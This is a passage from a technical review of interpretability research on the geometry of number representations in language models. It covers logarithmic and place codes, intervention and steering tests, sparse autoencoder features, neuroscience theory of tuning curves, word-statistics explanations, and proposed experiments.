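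The distances followed this pattern in all 16 upper-half layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and more loosely in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama layers with the strongest pattern, differences in the logarithm explained 83–88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. The number of digits, which changes between 99 and 100, also matters. On its own, it explained 8–15% of the variation, while log magnitude explained 55–63%.

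A place code can produce the same pattern. Suppose its units have identical bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms of two numbers differ by Δ, the squared distance between their activations is proportional to

1 − e^(−Δ²/4σ²).

This distance always grows with Δ, so it ranks pairs of numbers in the same order as a straight logarithmic line would. The rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in Llama therefore can't distinguish the two codes. The distance levels off once the tuning curves stop overlapping, whereas distance along a line keeps growing. But the paper compared only three distance formulas (linear, logarithmic and a power law), and each describes positions along a line. It acknowledges that similarity analysis doesn't determine the format.

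Distances also depend on every dimension, even if a computation uses only one. If a one-hot code for the digits has an extra coordinate equal to 0.05n for digit n, the distance from 0 to 9 is only 5% larger than the distance from 0 to 1, so the digits look almost equally far apart. Yet a later neuron could compare two digits using that coordinate alone.

The paper's causal tests gave mixed results. In the pre-registered test, the researcher shifted activations along a probe's direction for log magnitude while the model compared two numerals. The test failed its success criterion in both models. The paper attributes this to a ceiling effect, because both models already answered at least 97.6% of these prompts correctly.

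A follow-up used harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern is weak, the shift changed the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as a random direction did. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. (The paper gives the effect there as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 points in the text.)

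The paper concludes that Llama doesn't use the late geometry for comparison, at least along this direction. But Llama could also have finished the comparison before layer 23, just as Qwen2.5 finishes its own by the end of layer 15. The direction itself is also doubtful, because it comes from the probes that fitted perfectly at every layer.

### The same number in different tasks

A direction found with one kind of prompt may be wrong for another kind. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded how four language models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and primality. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics.

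In the mathematical model, the main dimensions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. The overlap was 36–42% for the closely related tasks of naming the next and previous numbers. Despite this separation, the numbers kept similar relations to one another. When Hu and colleagues rotated, shifted and scaled the average activations to line up different sets, the mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled the numbers.

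A test of how a model compares numbers should therefore use directions found in comparison prompts. A direction found in carrier sentences such as "The number is 17" could track magnitude well even if the model doesn't use it to compare numbers.

The study also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to the magnitude direction, at 88.8°, while the direction separating primes from composites was at 68.8°. The choice of numbers may explain much of the difference between these angles. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so magnitude cancels when we subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so some magnitude remains. Hu and colleagues didn't intervene on any of these directions.

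### Changing one direction, or moving along the curve

Interventions can show which code a computation reads if the two readings would give different answers. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 lie on a half circle, with n at the point (−cos 20n°, sin 20n°). The first coordinate increases with n, so a threshold reader can test whether n is at least 5 by checking whether this coordinate is positive. A matching reader uses both coordinates and picks the digit whose vector has the highest dot product with the activations.

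The table starts from the digit 1 and replaces one or both coordinates with those of 5.

| Coordinates taken from 5 | Resulting vector | Threshold reader | Matching reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.94, 0.34) | Below 5 | 1 |
| First only | (0.17, 0.34) | At least 5 | 6, barely ahead of 5 |
| Both | (0.17, 0.98) | At least 5 | 5 |
| Second only | (−0.94, 0.98) | Below 5 | 2 |

Changing only the first coordinate moves the vector off the curve. The threshold reader responds as if the digit were 5, but the matching reader gets a weak, ambiguous signal. Normalisation would restore the vector's length but not correct its direction. Changing only the second coordinate also moves the vector off the curve, but keeps the linear projection fixed. In this case, only the matching reader's answer changes.

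In a real model, the full move along the curve has to work before the other results mean much. If it fails, the model may have read the number at an earlier layer or may keep another copy elsewhere. If it works, there are three likely outcomes:

- Changing one direction works equally well, and moving off the curve with that projection fixed has no effect. The computation then reads a magnitude, at least over the range tested.
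- Changing one direction fails, and moving off the curve changes the answer. The computation then uses several dimensions of the curve, as matching and range detection do. Before accepting this, researchers should try other directions, because a badly chosen one would also fail.
- Changing one direction works, but moving off the curve also changes the answer. Either the computation uses both kinds of information, or the unnatural activations disrupt it. Equally large moves in random directions off the curve would help to tell which.

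Real results may fall between these outcomes. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar and Prasad, 2026) tested arithmetic concepts in language models by intervening either on all of a probe's directions or only on those that form a geometric shape. Intervening on the shape alone kept about 61% of the effect, using at most five dimensions where the probe used a median of nine. If the rest of the effect comes from dimensions outside the shape, a test that moves activations only along the curve would miss part of what the model reads.

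Pushing the activations beyond their normal range should switch off a range detector but not a threshold. However, a response that rises and then falls isn't enough to identify a place code. In the audit of 17 models, steering towards concepts such as Paris had this effect because strong steering damaged the output in general. The size of a push also needs to be comparable between models. The audit's unscaled steering vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream in different Qwen3 models.

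Replacing a value is also more informative than erasing a direction, as the failed tests on GPT-2 did, because we can predict which new answer the model should give after a replacement.

### Straight and curved paths between two ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the curve test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. In one task, the model worked out ages from prompts such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activations with 50 points between two ages, either along the curve or along a straight line.

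The model's probability moved through neighbouring ages in order along the curve, but jumped between ages that are far apart along the straight line. The straight paths also took the outputs further from the model's normal ones, scoring 13.5 on a measure of this deviation, compared with 5.2 for the curved paths.

These jumps rule out a reader that uses only one steadily rising direction. Along the straight line from 36 to 91, the projection onto such a direction passes through the value for every age in between, so the reader would output those ages in order. The same holds after normalisation, because the projection still changes continuously.

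But layer 28 is close to the output, and each age has its own answer, so the last layers have to pick one age from many, which is much like matching. We can't infer from this result how the model would compare two ages or test whether someone is over 65. Wurgaft and colleagues note that in their tasks the model outputs the concepts themselves, and they leave intermediate quantities to future work.

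The same method could test a comparison, using a prompt such as "Is this person older than 60?" If the model reads only one direction, the answer should change at the same projection on both paths. If it reads the curve, the two paths should give different answers at some points with equal projections.

### Looking at the later weights

We can use the weights of later components to check which code those components read, without creating unnatural activations. For a neuron that reads the stream through weights w and bias b, we can compute w·x(n) + b at every value n, where x(n) is the average activation vector for n. If the result rises steadily over the whole range, the neuron reads a magnitude. If it is positive only for some values in the middle, the neuron picks out a range.

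A linear readout can rise and then fall along a curve, but not along a straight line. In the half-circle example, a neuron that subtracts 0.9 from the second coordinate is positive only for the digits 4 and 5. A gated neuron's output can rise and then fall even along a straight line, so we have to plot its two readouts separately.

A readout that rises smoothly could come from any storage code. But if a readout is too low at a few rare values and right at their neighbours, the model probably learned a separate weight for each value. A single shared weight could produce such isolated errors only if the encoder misplaced those values.

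Checking which features of a sparse autoencoder each neuron reads may not show which code the neuron uses, because the autoencoder can create ranges of its own, as the transcoder may have done with GPT-2's start years. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built artificial activations from known shapes such as circles, helices and line segments, and trained autoencoders with different limits on how many features could be active at once. The underlying shapes stayed the same, but the way the features represented them changed with the limit. With a limit of about four, a small group of features together represented each whole shape. Autoencoders with a lower limit split the shapes among unrelated features, and those with a higher limit spread each shape across many redundant features.

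Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that features covered limited, overlapping stretches of the curve for years. Most autoencoders also had features for the last digit of the year, which were active once every ten years. For the days of the week, the boundaries between features depended on the type of autoencoder. Bump-shaped features are therefore weak evidence that a later computation reads ranges.

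They also argue that changing a single feature pushes the activations off the curve, which would explain why steering with one feature often fails. The model may still use the quantity even when such steering fails. For the weight test, applying the weights directly to the average activations is safer, because these averages don't depend on how an autoencoder divides the curve.

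## Whether downstream demands shape the geometry a model learns

One hypothesis is that later components shape which code a model learns. During training, gradients flow back through every component that uses a quantity, and those gradients should push the quantity's representation towards a code that suits the component. Gradients from a neuron that tests thresholds would then push towards a magnitude code, and gradients from a head that matches two quantities would push towards a curve.

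The main rival hypothesis is that the geometry follows the statistics of the text. Nearby years appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns which words occur together gives those years similar vectors, whatever it later computes from them.

A third explanation is that the model packs many values into few dimensions, which was enough to produce a rippled curve in the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues. But packing works on similarities that already exist. Something else, perhaps the text or the later components, has to make 41 more similar to 42 than to 90.

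### How a reader changes what it reads

Suppose a later component computes the readout s = w·x(n) + b from the activation vector x(n). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to that vector is

∂L/∂x(n) = (∂L/∂s) w.

The factor in brackets can differ for every n, but w is always the same. One reader can therefore move the activations along only one direction at any moment, and K readers can move them along at most K directions. A magnitude reader stretches the representation along w and leaves any bends in other directions unchanged. Something else has to remove those bends, such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Consistent with this, the embeddings in small transformers that Singh trained to compare items in a ranked list never formed a line without weight decay.

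The gradient is also proportional to the reader's weights, so a reader that hasn't learned anything yet barely changes the representation. In the simplest example, the encoder has one weight a, the reader has one weight c, and training minimises ½(ac − 1)². Gradient descent changes a at the rate c(1 − ac) and c at the rate a(1 − ac). If both weights start at a small value α, they grow exponentially at first and approach 1 after about ln(1/α) time units, which is 2.3 for α = 0.1 and 6.9 for α = 0.001. The loss stays almost flat for most of this period and then drops quickly.

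The component that reads a representation can sometimes adapt to it, so the encoder doesn't always have to change. When Qwen2.5 compares two numbers, for example, it uses a linear readout of a curved representation. Downstream demands affect the encoder's geometry most when the existing code makes the required function hard or impossible to read out.

### Tuning curves designed for their readers

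The clearest formal version of the first hypothesis comes from neuroscience. In *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, Salinas (2006) asks why some sensory neurons have bump-shaped tuning curves while others have monotonic ones. The usual theory, that neurons maximise the information they carry about a stimulus, had not explained the monotonic curves. Salinas cites Romo and colleagues (1999), who found neurons with monotonic curves in a comparison task. He also cites Guigon (2003) on computing with populations of such neurons, but writes that it wasn't clear whether monotonic curves have any advantage for learning.

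In Salinas's model, n sensory neurons respond to M stimuli and drive a larger number N of downstream neurons. Each downstream neuron computes a weighted sum of the sensory responses, and this sum should come as close as possible to a desired response. For any set of tuning curves, Salinas finds the best weights and measures the squared error that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error depends on the tuning curves, their noise, how often each stimulus occurs, and the correlation matrix of the desired responses,

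Φ(k, l) = (1/N) Σ F(k) F(l),

where F(k) is a downstream neuron's desired response to stimulus k and the sum runs over all N downstream neurons. An entry of Φ is large when the downstream neurons should respond alike to two stimuli. The matrix is therefore a table of similarities between stimuli, based on what the readers have to do with them.

If all stimuli are equally common and there is no noise, the smallest possible error with n tuning curves is

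1 − (λ₁ + … + λₙ)/M,

where λ₁ to λₙ are the n largest eigenvalues of Φ. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the desired responses one pattern across the stimuli accounts for, and all M eigenvalues add up to M. With a few large eigenvalues, a few curves are enough. For a single noisy neuron whose tuning curve is an eigenvector of Φ, the error is 1 − (λ/M)·ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is its mean squared response divided by its noise variance.

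We can apply the noise-free formula to the values 0 to 99 and two families of readers. One contains all 99 thresholds, and the other contains 100 detectors, each of which should respond to a single value. As in Salinas's calculations, we first subtract each function's mean.

| Noise-free tuning curves | Smallest error for thresholds | Smallest error for single values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
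| 3 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

These errors come from the same spectra that explain why a greater-than table in GPT-2 can be approximated with few components, while an equality table needs many. The best single curve for the thresholds falls steadily across the range, like half a cosine wave. For the single-value detectors, every curve with a mean of zero is equally good.

### Four families of downstream functions

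Salinas then searched by computer for the best sets of two, four and eight noisy tuning curves on 50 stimuli. He described each curve by four numbers, which allowed bumps and monotonic curves with many widths and slopes. He computed Φ from 5,000 random functions in each of four families:

- fast oscillations, each the sum of eight sine waves with random phases and amplitudes
- slow oscillations
- monotonic functions that level off
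- monotonic functions that keep growing, such as exponentials.

The best tuning curves for both families of oscillating downstream functions had peaks, which were wider for the slower oscillations. Both monotonic families gave monotonic tuning curves. The noise and the stimulus frequencies were the same in all four cases, so the differences came only from the downstream functions. The result also held with more noise, with a penalty on total activity, and with unequal stimulus frequencies.

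Changing how often each stimulus occurred never produced monotonic curves on its own. The same result holds when accuracy matters more for some stimuli than for others, because an important stimulus has the same effect in the error formula as a common one. Monotonic curves appeared only when the downstream functions had a monotonic trend.

Frequencies did affect the width of the bumps. In bats, many neurons respond best to a certain echo delay, and those that prefer longer delays have wider tuning curves. Salinas obtained this pattern by assuming that a bat's movements have to change faster as it gets closer to its prey. Making long delays more or less common than short ones could also widen some curves, but the effect was weak, needed high noise, and put the narrow curves at the common delays. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also get wider at higher counts. In an ordinary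 text collection, high counts are rarer than low ones because every long line passes through the low counts first, so frequency could contribute to this widening.

Salinas describes a comparison of 24 mammal species that comes close to a natural experiment on downstream demands. Their accuracy in locating sounds ranges from about 1° in humans and elephants to about 30° in mice and horses. Animals turn towards a sound to look at its source, and a species with a narrow area of sharp vision has to turn more precisely. Across species, sound-localisation thresholds have a correlation of 0.92 with the width of that area, but only −0.31 with the sharpness of vision. The model predicts that tuning curves differ in the same way, but the comparison doesn't test this because its data describe only behaviour.

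### What the model leaves open

The model has limited implications for language models because its readers are linear, its tuning curves have restricted shapes, and its error stays the same when the code is remixed.

A nonlinear reader can build bumps from a magnitude code with a few neurons, as in the hat function. A transformer has such neurons after almost every attention layer, so its code doesn't have to match the functions it will compute as closely. Robinson (2006) writes in *For Some Sensory Neurons, Motor Response Shapes Their Output*, a summary for the same journal, that monotonic curves are the most efficient choice for monotonic outputs, but that single-peaked curves can produce them too. Robinson also points out that complex nervous systems have several layers of neurons between the two groups that the model connects directly.

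Salinas checked the second limit by allowing any positive, bounded tuning curves and requiring sparse weights instead. The curves became much more variable and often had several peaks. Their monotonicity still depended on the downstream functions, and stimulus frequencies alone still couldn't make the curves strongly monotonic.

The third limit matters most for geometry. Replacing the tuning curves r by A⁻¹r, for any invertible matrix A, changes nothing downstream if the weights w change to wA. For the thresholds on 0 to 99, the best two curves without noise are cos θ and cos 2θ, where θ goes from almost 0 to almost π as the value increases. The second of these falls and then rises again. But the two mixtures

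cos θ + ¼ cos 2θ and cos θ − ¼ cos 2θ

both fall steadily over the whole range, and adding or subtracting them recovers the original curves. Both pairs therefore have the same error, 0.24. If we looked at single units, one pair would seem to include a U-shaped code and the other would seem to be purely monotonic.

When every neuron has the same amount of noise, only rotations of the activations leave the error unchanged, so the distances between activations are no longer arbitrary, though the shapes of individual tuning curves still are. In a language model, downstream demands can therefore determine which functions of a quantity are easy to read without determining whether the responses of individual units rise steadily or have peaks.

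### A small transformer learning to break lines

Researchers can check during training whether the geometry appears when a model starts to need it. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. Its performance improved in an abrupt phase change, which Chaudhari attributes mainly to the appearance of an ordered, one-dimensional curve for the character count. The model began to predict line breaks accurately at the same time.

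At different points in training, Chaudhari also removed the subspace that contains the count. At first this had no effect. As the curve took its final shape, the removal increased the loss more and more and suppressed the line-break token. The model therefore came to depend on the count while the curve was forming.

In the weights, the transition looked like an escape from a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, and a direction of negative curvature appeared temporarily. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition. The two-weight example behaves the same way, since its loss has a saddle point at a = c = 0 and smaller starting weights stay near it for longer. We would expect this if an encoder and its reader have to grow together.

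The experiment is good evidence that learning to predict line breaks creates the count representation. No token gives the character count, so the model can't learn the geometry from the contexts in which a number word appears. The experiment is much weaker evidence about why the representation has a particular shape. With one fixed line width, the model has to test whether the count plus the next word's length exceeds a constant, and a straight line is enough for that. Training the same model on many widths would require it to relate two varying quantities, so a change in the curve would be more informative.

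### Rank codes from neighbouring pairs

Learning a magnitude clearly helps with transitive inference. Models train on neighbouring pairs in a hidden ranking and then have to order items that are further apart, which is easy if the model assigns each item a rank, as in the additive model of Cheng and Lippl.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studied the task with seven images of handwritten characters. In one version, the ranking stayed the same throughout training and the model had to store it in its weights. In another, each sequence had a new random ranking, and the context contained every neighbouring pair with its label. The paper also trained models on 50,000 sequences of linear regression problems, then tested them on transitive inference without further training. It argues that training on regression supports transitive inference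 because the model learns to give each item its own number, and that keeping the weights small favours one consistent ranking over memorising each pair. If this is right, a code can also reflect the demands of an earlier task.

The same demand can lead to different solutions. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found networks that generalised perfectly despite having no obvious transitive structure before training. These networks solved the task in different ways, which led to different predictions about behaviour and neural activity. When people performed a version that required working memory, their behaviour was inconsistent with a class of networks that typically used an intuitive solution.

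These experiments also don't separate the two main hypotheses. In Singh's training data, neighbouring items occur together and distant items never do. An embedding that reflected only which items occur together would also keep neighbours close. It wouldn't encode which end of the ranking is higher, but a reader could learn that from the labels. An experiment would have to make all pairs equally common to show that the required answers create the order.

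Singh also examined a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best match between rank and a principal component was about 0.81 for digits but 0.41 for months. Singh attributes the lower figure to the months forming a cycle, which doesn't fit on a line. Both hypotheses predict this difference, because December is close to January both in text and in questions about dates. The probe directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly at right angles to one another, so the model has no general direction for order.

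### Fine-tuning an existing geometry

Fine-tuning changes the demands on a model that already has a geometry. Todd and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small additions to a model's weights, on questions such as which month is four months after June. Training Llama-3.1-8B on sums of up to 24 raised its accuracy on sums of up to 96 from 36.3% to 71.9%.

Training made the periods that the model already uses for ordinary addition clearer. At layer 18, the fit to ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 improved by 0.23 in R² on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. If the final answer shaped the representation directly, we might expect a circle of period 12 to become clearer instead. But the training signal reached layer 18 through later layers that already convert ordinary sums into months, so it strengthened the representation those layers already use.

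Even these clearer circles don't explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by instead copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. The circles may have become clearer as a side effect of other changes.

Line breaking gave even less evidence that a task's demands shape the geometry. After fine-tuning on newline prediction, the fit of the activations to an ideal helix rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. Todd and colleagues also trained an adapter to improve the helix, without training it on the model's output. This raised the fit to 0.93 and nearly halved the average error, to 7.3 characters, but the model trained on newline prediction had a lower error, 4.6, despite its less regular helix. Training an adapter only on geometry also helped with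 months (73.3%), so improving a representation can improve the behaviour that depends on it.

### Circles and curves from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give the rival hypothesis a detailed mathematical form in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from which words occur near each other and have no later layers that add or compare numbers. Yet these models' vectors for months lie on a circle, and those for years lie on a rippled curve, as in language models.

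The explanation has three steps:

1. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) the overall frequency of word i. The embeddings approximate a table whose entries are close to log[P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j))]. An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors reproduces the entry for that pair.
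2. For months and years, the entry depends mainly on the time between the two words. April and June are related in the same way as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.
3. A table that depends only on distance has waves as its main components. If the values form a cycle, like the months, the waves repeat around it and the longest one gives a circle. If the range has ends, as with years, the waves fit between the ends and form an open curve.

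In real text, the entries fall roughly as e^(−d/σ) with the distance d, where σ sets how quickly two words become unrelated. The theory then gives each wave an amplitude of √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where k is the number of radians the wave turns per unit of distance. Long waves have small k and large amplitudes, so they dominate plots of two principal components. The shorter waves produce the ripples. Adding up enough waves also recovers the year, which explains why linear probes succeed on these embeddings.

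Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur near one another by removing those counts from statistics for the English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings built from the remaining counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out May, which is also a verb.) Seasonal words such as "ski" seem to provide the missing information, because they occur more often near some months than others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

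This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need arithmetic circuits to learn ordered circles and curves. But the theory applies to word embeddings, and a language model can change its representations with context. When the context made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Co-occurrence also can't explain the geometry of a character count, which has to come from how the model computes and uses the count.

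How a model computes a quantity may affect the geometry it learns. Bassi and Tomar found clean geometry where the quantity follows directly from the tokens' identity, as with brackets and table columns. Where the model had to extract the quantity, the geometry was higher-dimensional or incoherent. Numerical magnitude had no coherent curve, even though linear probes could read it well. An explanation based only on downstream readers or only on word statistics leaves out this effect.

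### Distances that follow the concept

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a related account that concerns distances instead of word counts. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own direction, that directions change continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity between the directions of nearby values depends only on the distance between those values. Under these assumptions, they prove that lengths along the curve of directions are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends.

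They tested this on years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years followed the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart along it. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better than differences in years, with a correlation of 0.99. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so this is a logarithmic scale of how long ago each year was. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901.

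The fit describes the geometry but doesn't identify its cause. Text may distinguish recent years more sharply because more of it is about them. Downstream computations may also need finer distinctions between recent years, for example to order recent events. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. They also used features from a sparse autoencoder, which may have affected the distances.

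Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend their representations so that linear operations can compute more functions, which is close to the first hypothesis. On a short arc, a linear readout can recover the value itself. If the curve also has coordinates proportional to the square and the cube of the value, linear readouts can produce any cubic function of it. Both hypotheses can be true of the same curve, because text can determine which values are similar while the readouts determine how many dimensions are useful.

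### Two causes can predict the same curve

The shape of a number curve may not reveal what produced it. Suppose the readers need every threshold, with equal importance. A thermometer code has one unit for each threshold, so the squared distance between two values m and n is |m − n|. Now suppose that there are no threshold readers, and that the dot products of unit-length vectors follow the exponential pattern that Karkada and colleagues found in text. The squared distance is then

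2 − 2e^(−|m − n|/σ).

If σ is much larger than the range, this is close to 2|m − n|/σ, which is proportional to the distance in the thermometer code. With 100 values and σ = 1,000, values 99 apart have a squared distance 9.5 times that of values 10 apart, compared with 9.9 times in the thermometer code.

Vectors with proportional distances have the same principal components, apart from overall size. The thresholds and the slowly changing word statistics therefore both give a half wave with about 61% of the variance, then a full wave with 15%, and so on, which produces nearly the same rippled curve. At the other extreme, a very small σ makes all values about equally far apart, which is also the spacing required when each reader detects one exact value.

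Finding waves in a model's activations is therefore consistent with both hypotheses. Finding the same waves in several models is too, because different language models learn from similar text and also have to answer similar questions about numbers.

### Many readers of one representation

A language model usually uses the same number in many downstream computations. One may compare it with another number, a second may add it to something, and a third may copy it. When demands are mixed like this in Salinas's model, Φ becomes the average of the matrices for the separate demands.

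Salinas considered how the eyes should move when an object is nearer or further than the point where they are looking. They should turn inwards if the object is much nearer and outwards if it is much further, so the required response is predictable at both ends of the range. Near the middle, many different movements are possible. He modelled these responses as a monotonic function plus an oscillation confined to the middle. The best tuning curves were a mixture of monotonic curves, single bumps, and bumps added to a monotonic trend. Neurons in area V4 of the visual cortex have the same three kinds of tuning curves.

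We can do the same calculation for numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose half of the variation in the desired responses comes from threshold readers and half from readers that each detect one units digit. The half wave then accounts for about 30% of the total variation and the full wave for about 8%. The next nine dimensions account for about 6% each and contain the circles of periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2 and the alternation between odd and even.

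The result resembles the number helices found in models that add, which combine a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. However, the calculation also gives circles of periods 10/3 and 5/2. The resemblance doesn't show that addition causes the helix, because numbers with the same last digit may occur in similar contexts, as round numbers and prices ending in 9 do.

The calculation also depends on how much each demand contributes. If the units-digit readers accounted for only 10% of the variation, their nine dimensions would have about 1% each, and several more threshold waves would rank ahead of them. A model with few dimensions available would then lose the units digit first. Adding a new task to a model's training could therefore change its geometry a lot or hardly at all, depending on which functions the existing readers need.

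### Changing only the required answer

The missing experiment would keep the inputs and their frequencies fixed and change only the output. The inputs could be pairs of values (a, b) from 0 to 99, with an arbitrary symbol for each value. Half of the pairs would contain the same value twice, and the other half would be drawn evenly from the 9,900 ordered pairs of different values. Swapping any two symbols would leave these frequencies unchanged, so the inputs alone would not show which values are neighbours.

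Separate copies of the same network would then learn four yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | The answer is yes if | Share of yes answers | Geometry expected if the output shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | a is larger than b | 25% | One direction that rises with the value |
| Exact match | a equals b | 50% | Separate points in no particular order |
| Near match | a and b differ by at most 3 | 53% | A smooth curve on which only nearby values are similar |
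| Modulus | a is one to four steps ahead of b on a ten-step clock | 20% | A circle on which values ten apart coincide |

If the geometry depends only on the input frequencies, the points in all four networks should be in no particular order. Exact matching treats all values alike, so it can't produce a smooth number curve even if the output does shape the geometry. Something else must therefore make neighbouring character counts similar in Haiku, where they form a smooth curve, such as noise in the count or boundary heads that respond over a range.

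Each task should also have two versions, one in which the decision depends on an attention score and one in which it depends on an MLP. Two MLP neurons can detect a near match from a single magnitude direction, but an attention score can pick out a middle value only if the values lie on a curve. If the representation curves only in the attention version, its geometry depends on which component reads it as well as on the task.

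This distinction is harder to apply to language models because their required outputs are tokens in the training text, so the full statistics of the text already include the demands. The hypotheses differ only if "statistics" means something simpler, such as which tokens occur near each other. The comparison task separates the hypotheses in this sense. Among the pairs of different values, 80 is the larger first number in 80 pairs and the smaller second number in 19, so it occurs with "yes" in 99 pairs, as does every other value. Counts that ignore position therefore contain no information about numerical order, although the answers depend on it.

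A further version could put the two influences in conflict. Neighbours in a second, shuffled order would be paired most often, while the correct answers would still follow the original order. Researchers could measure distances between activations throughout training to see which order the network learned and whether one replaced the other. They could then freeze each encoder, train new readers for the other three tasks, and count the examples and neurons each reader needs.
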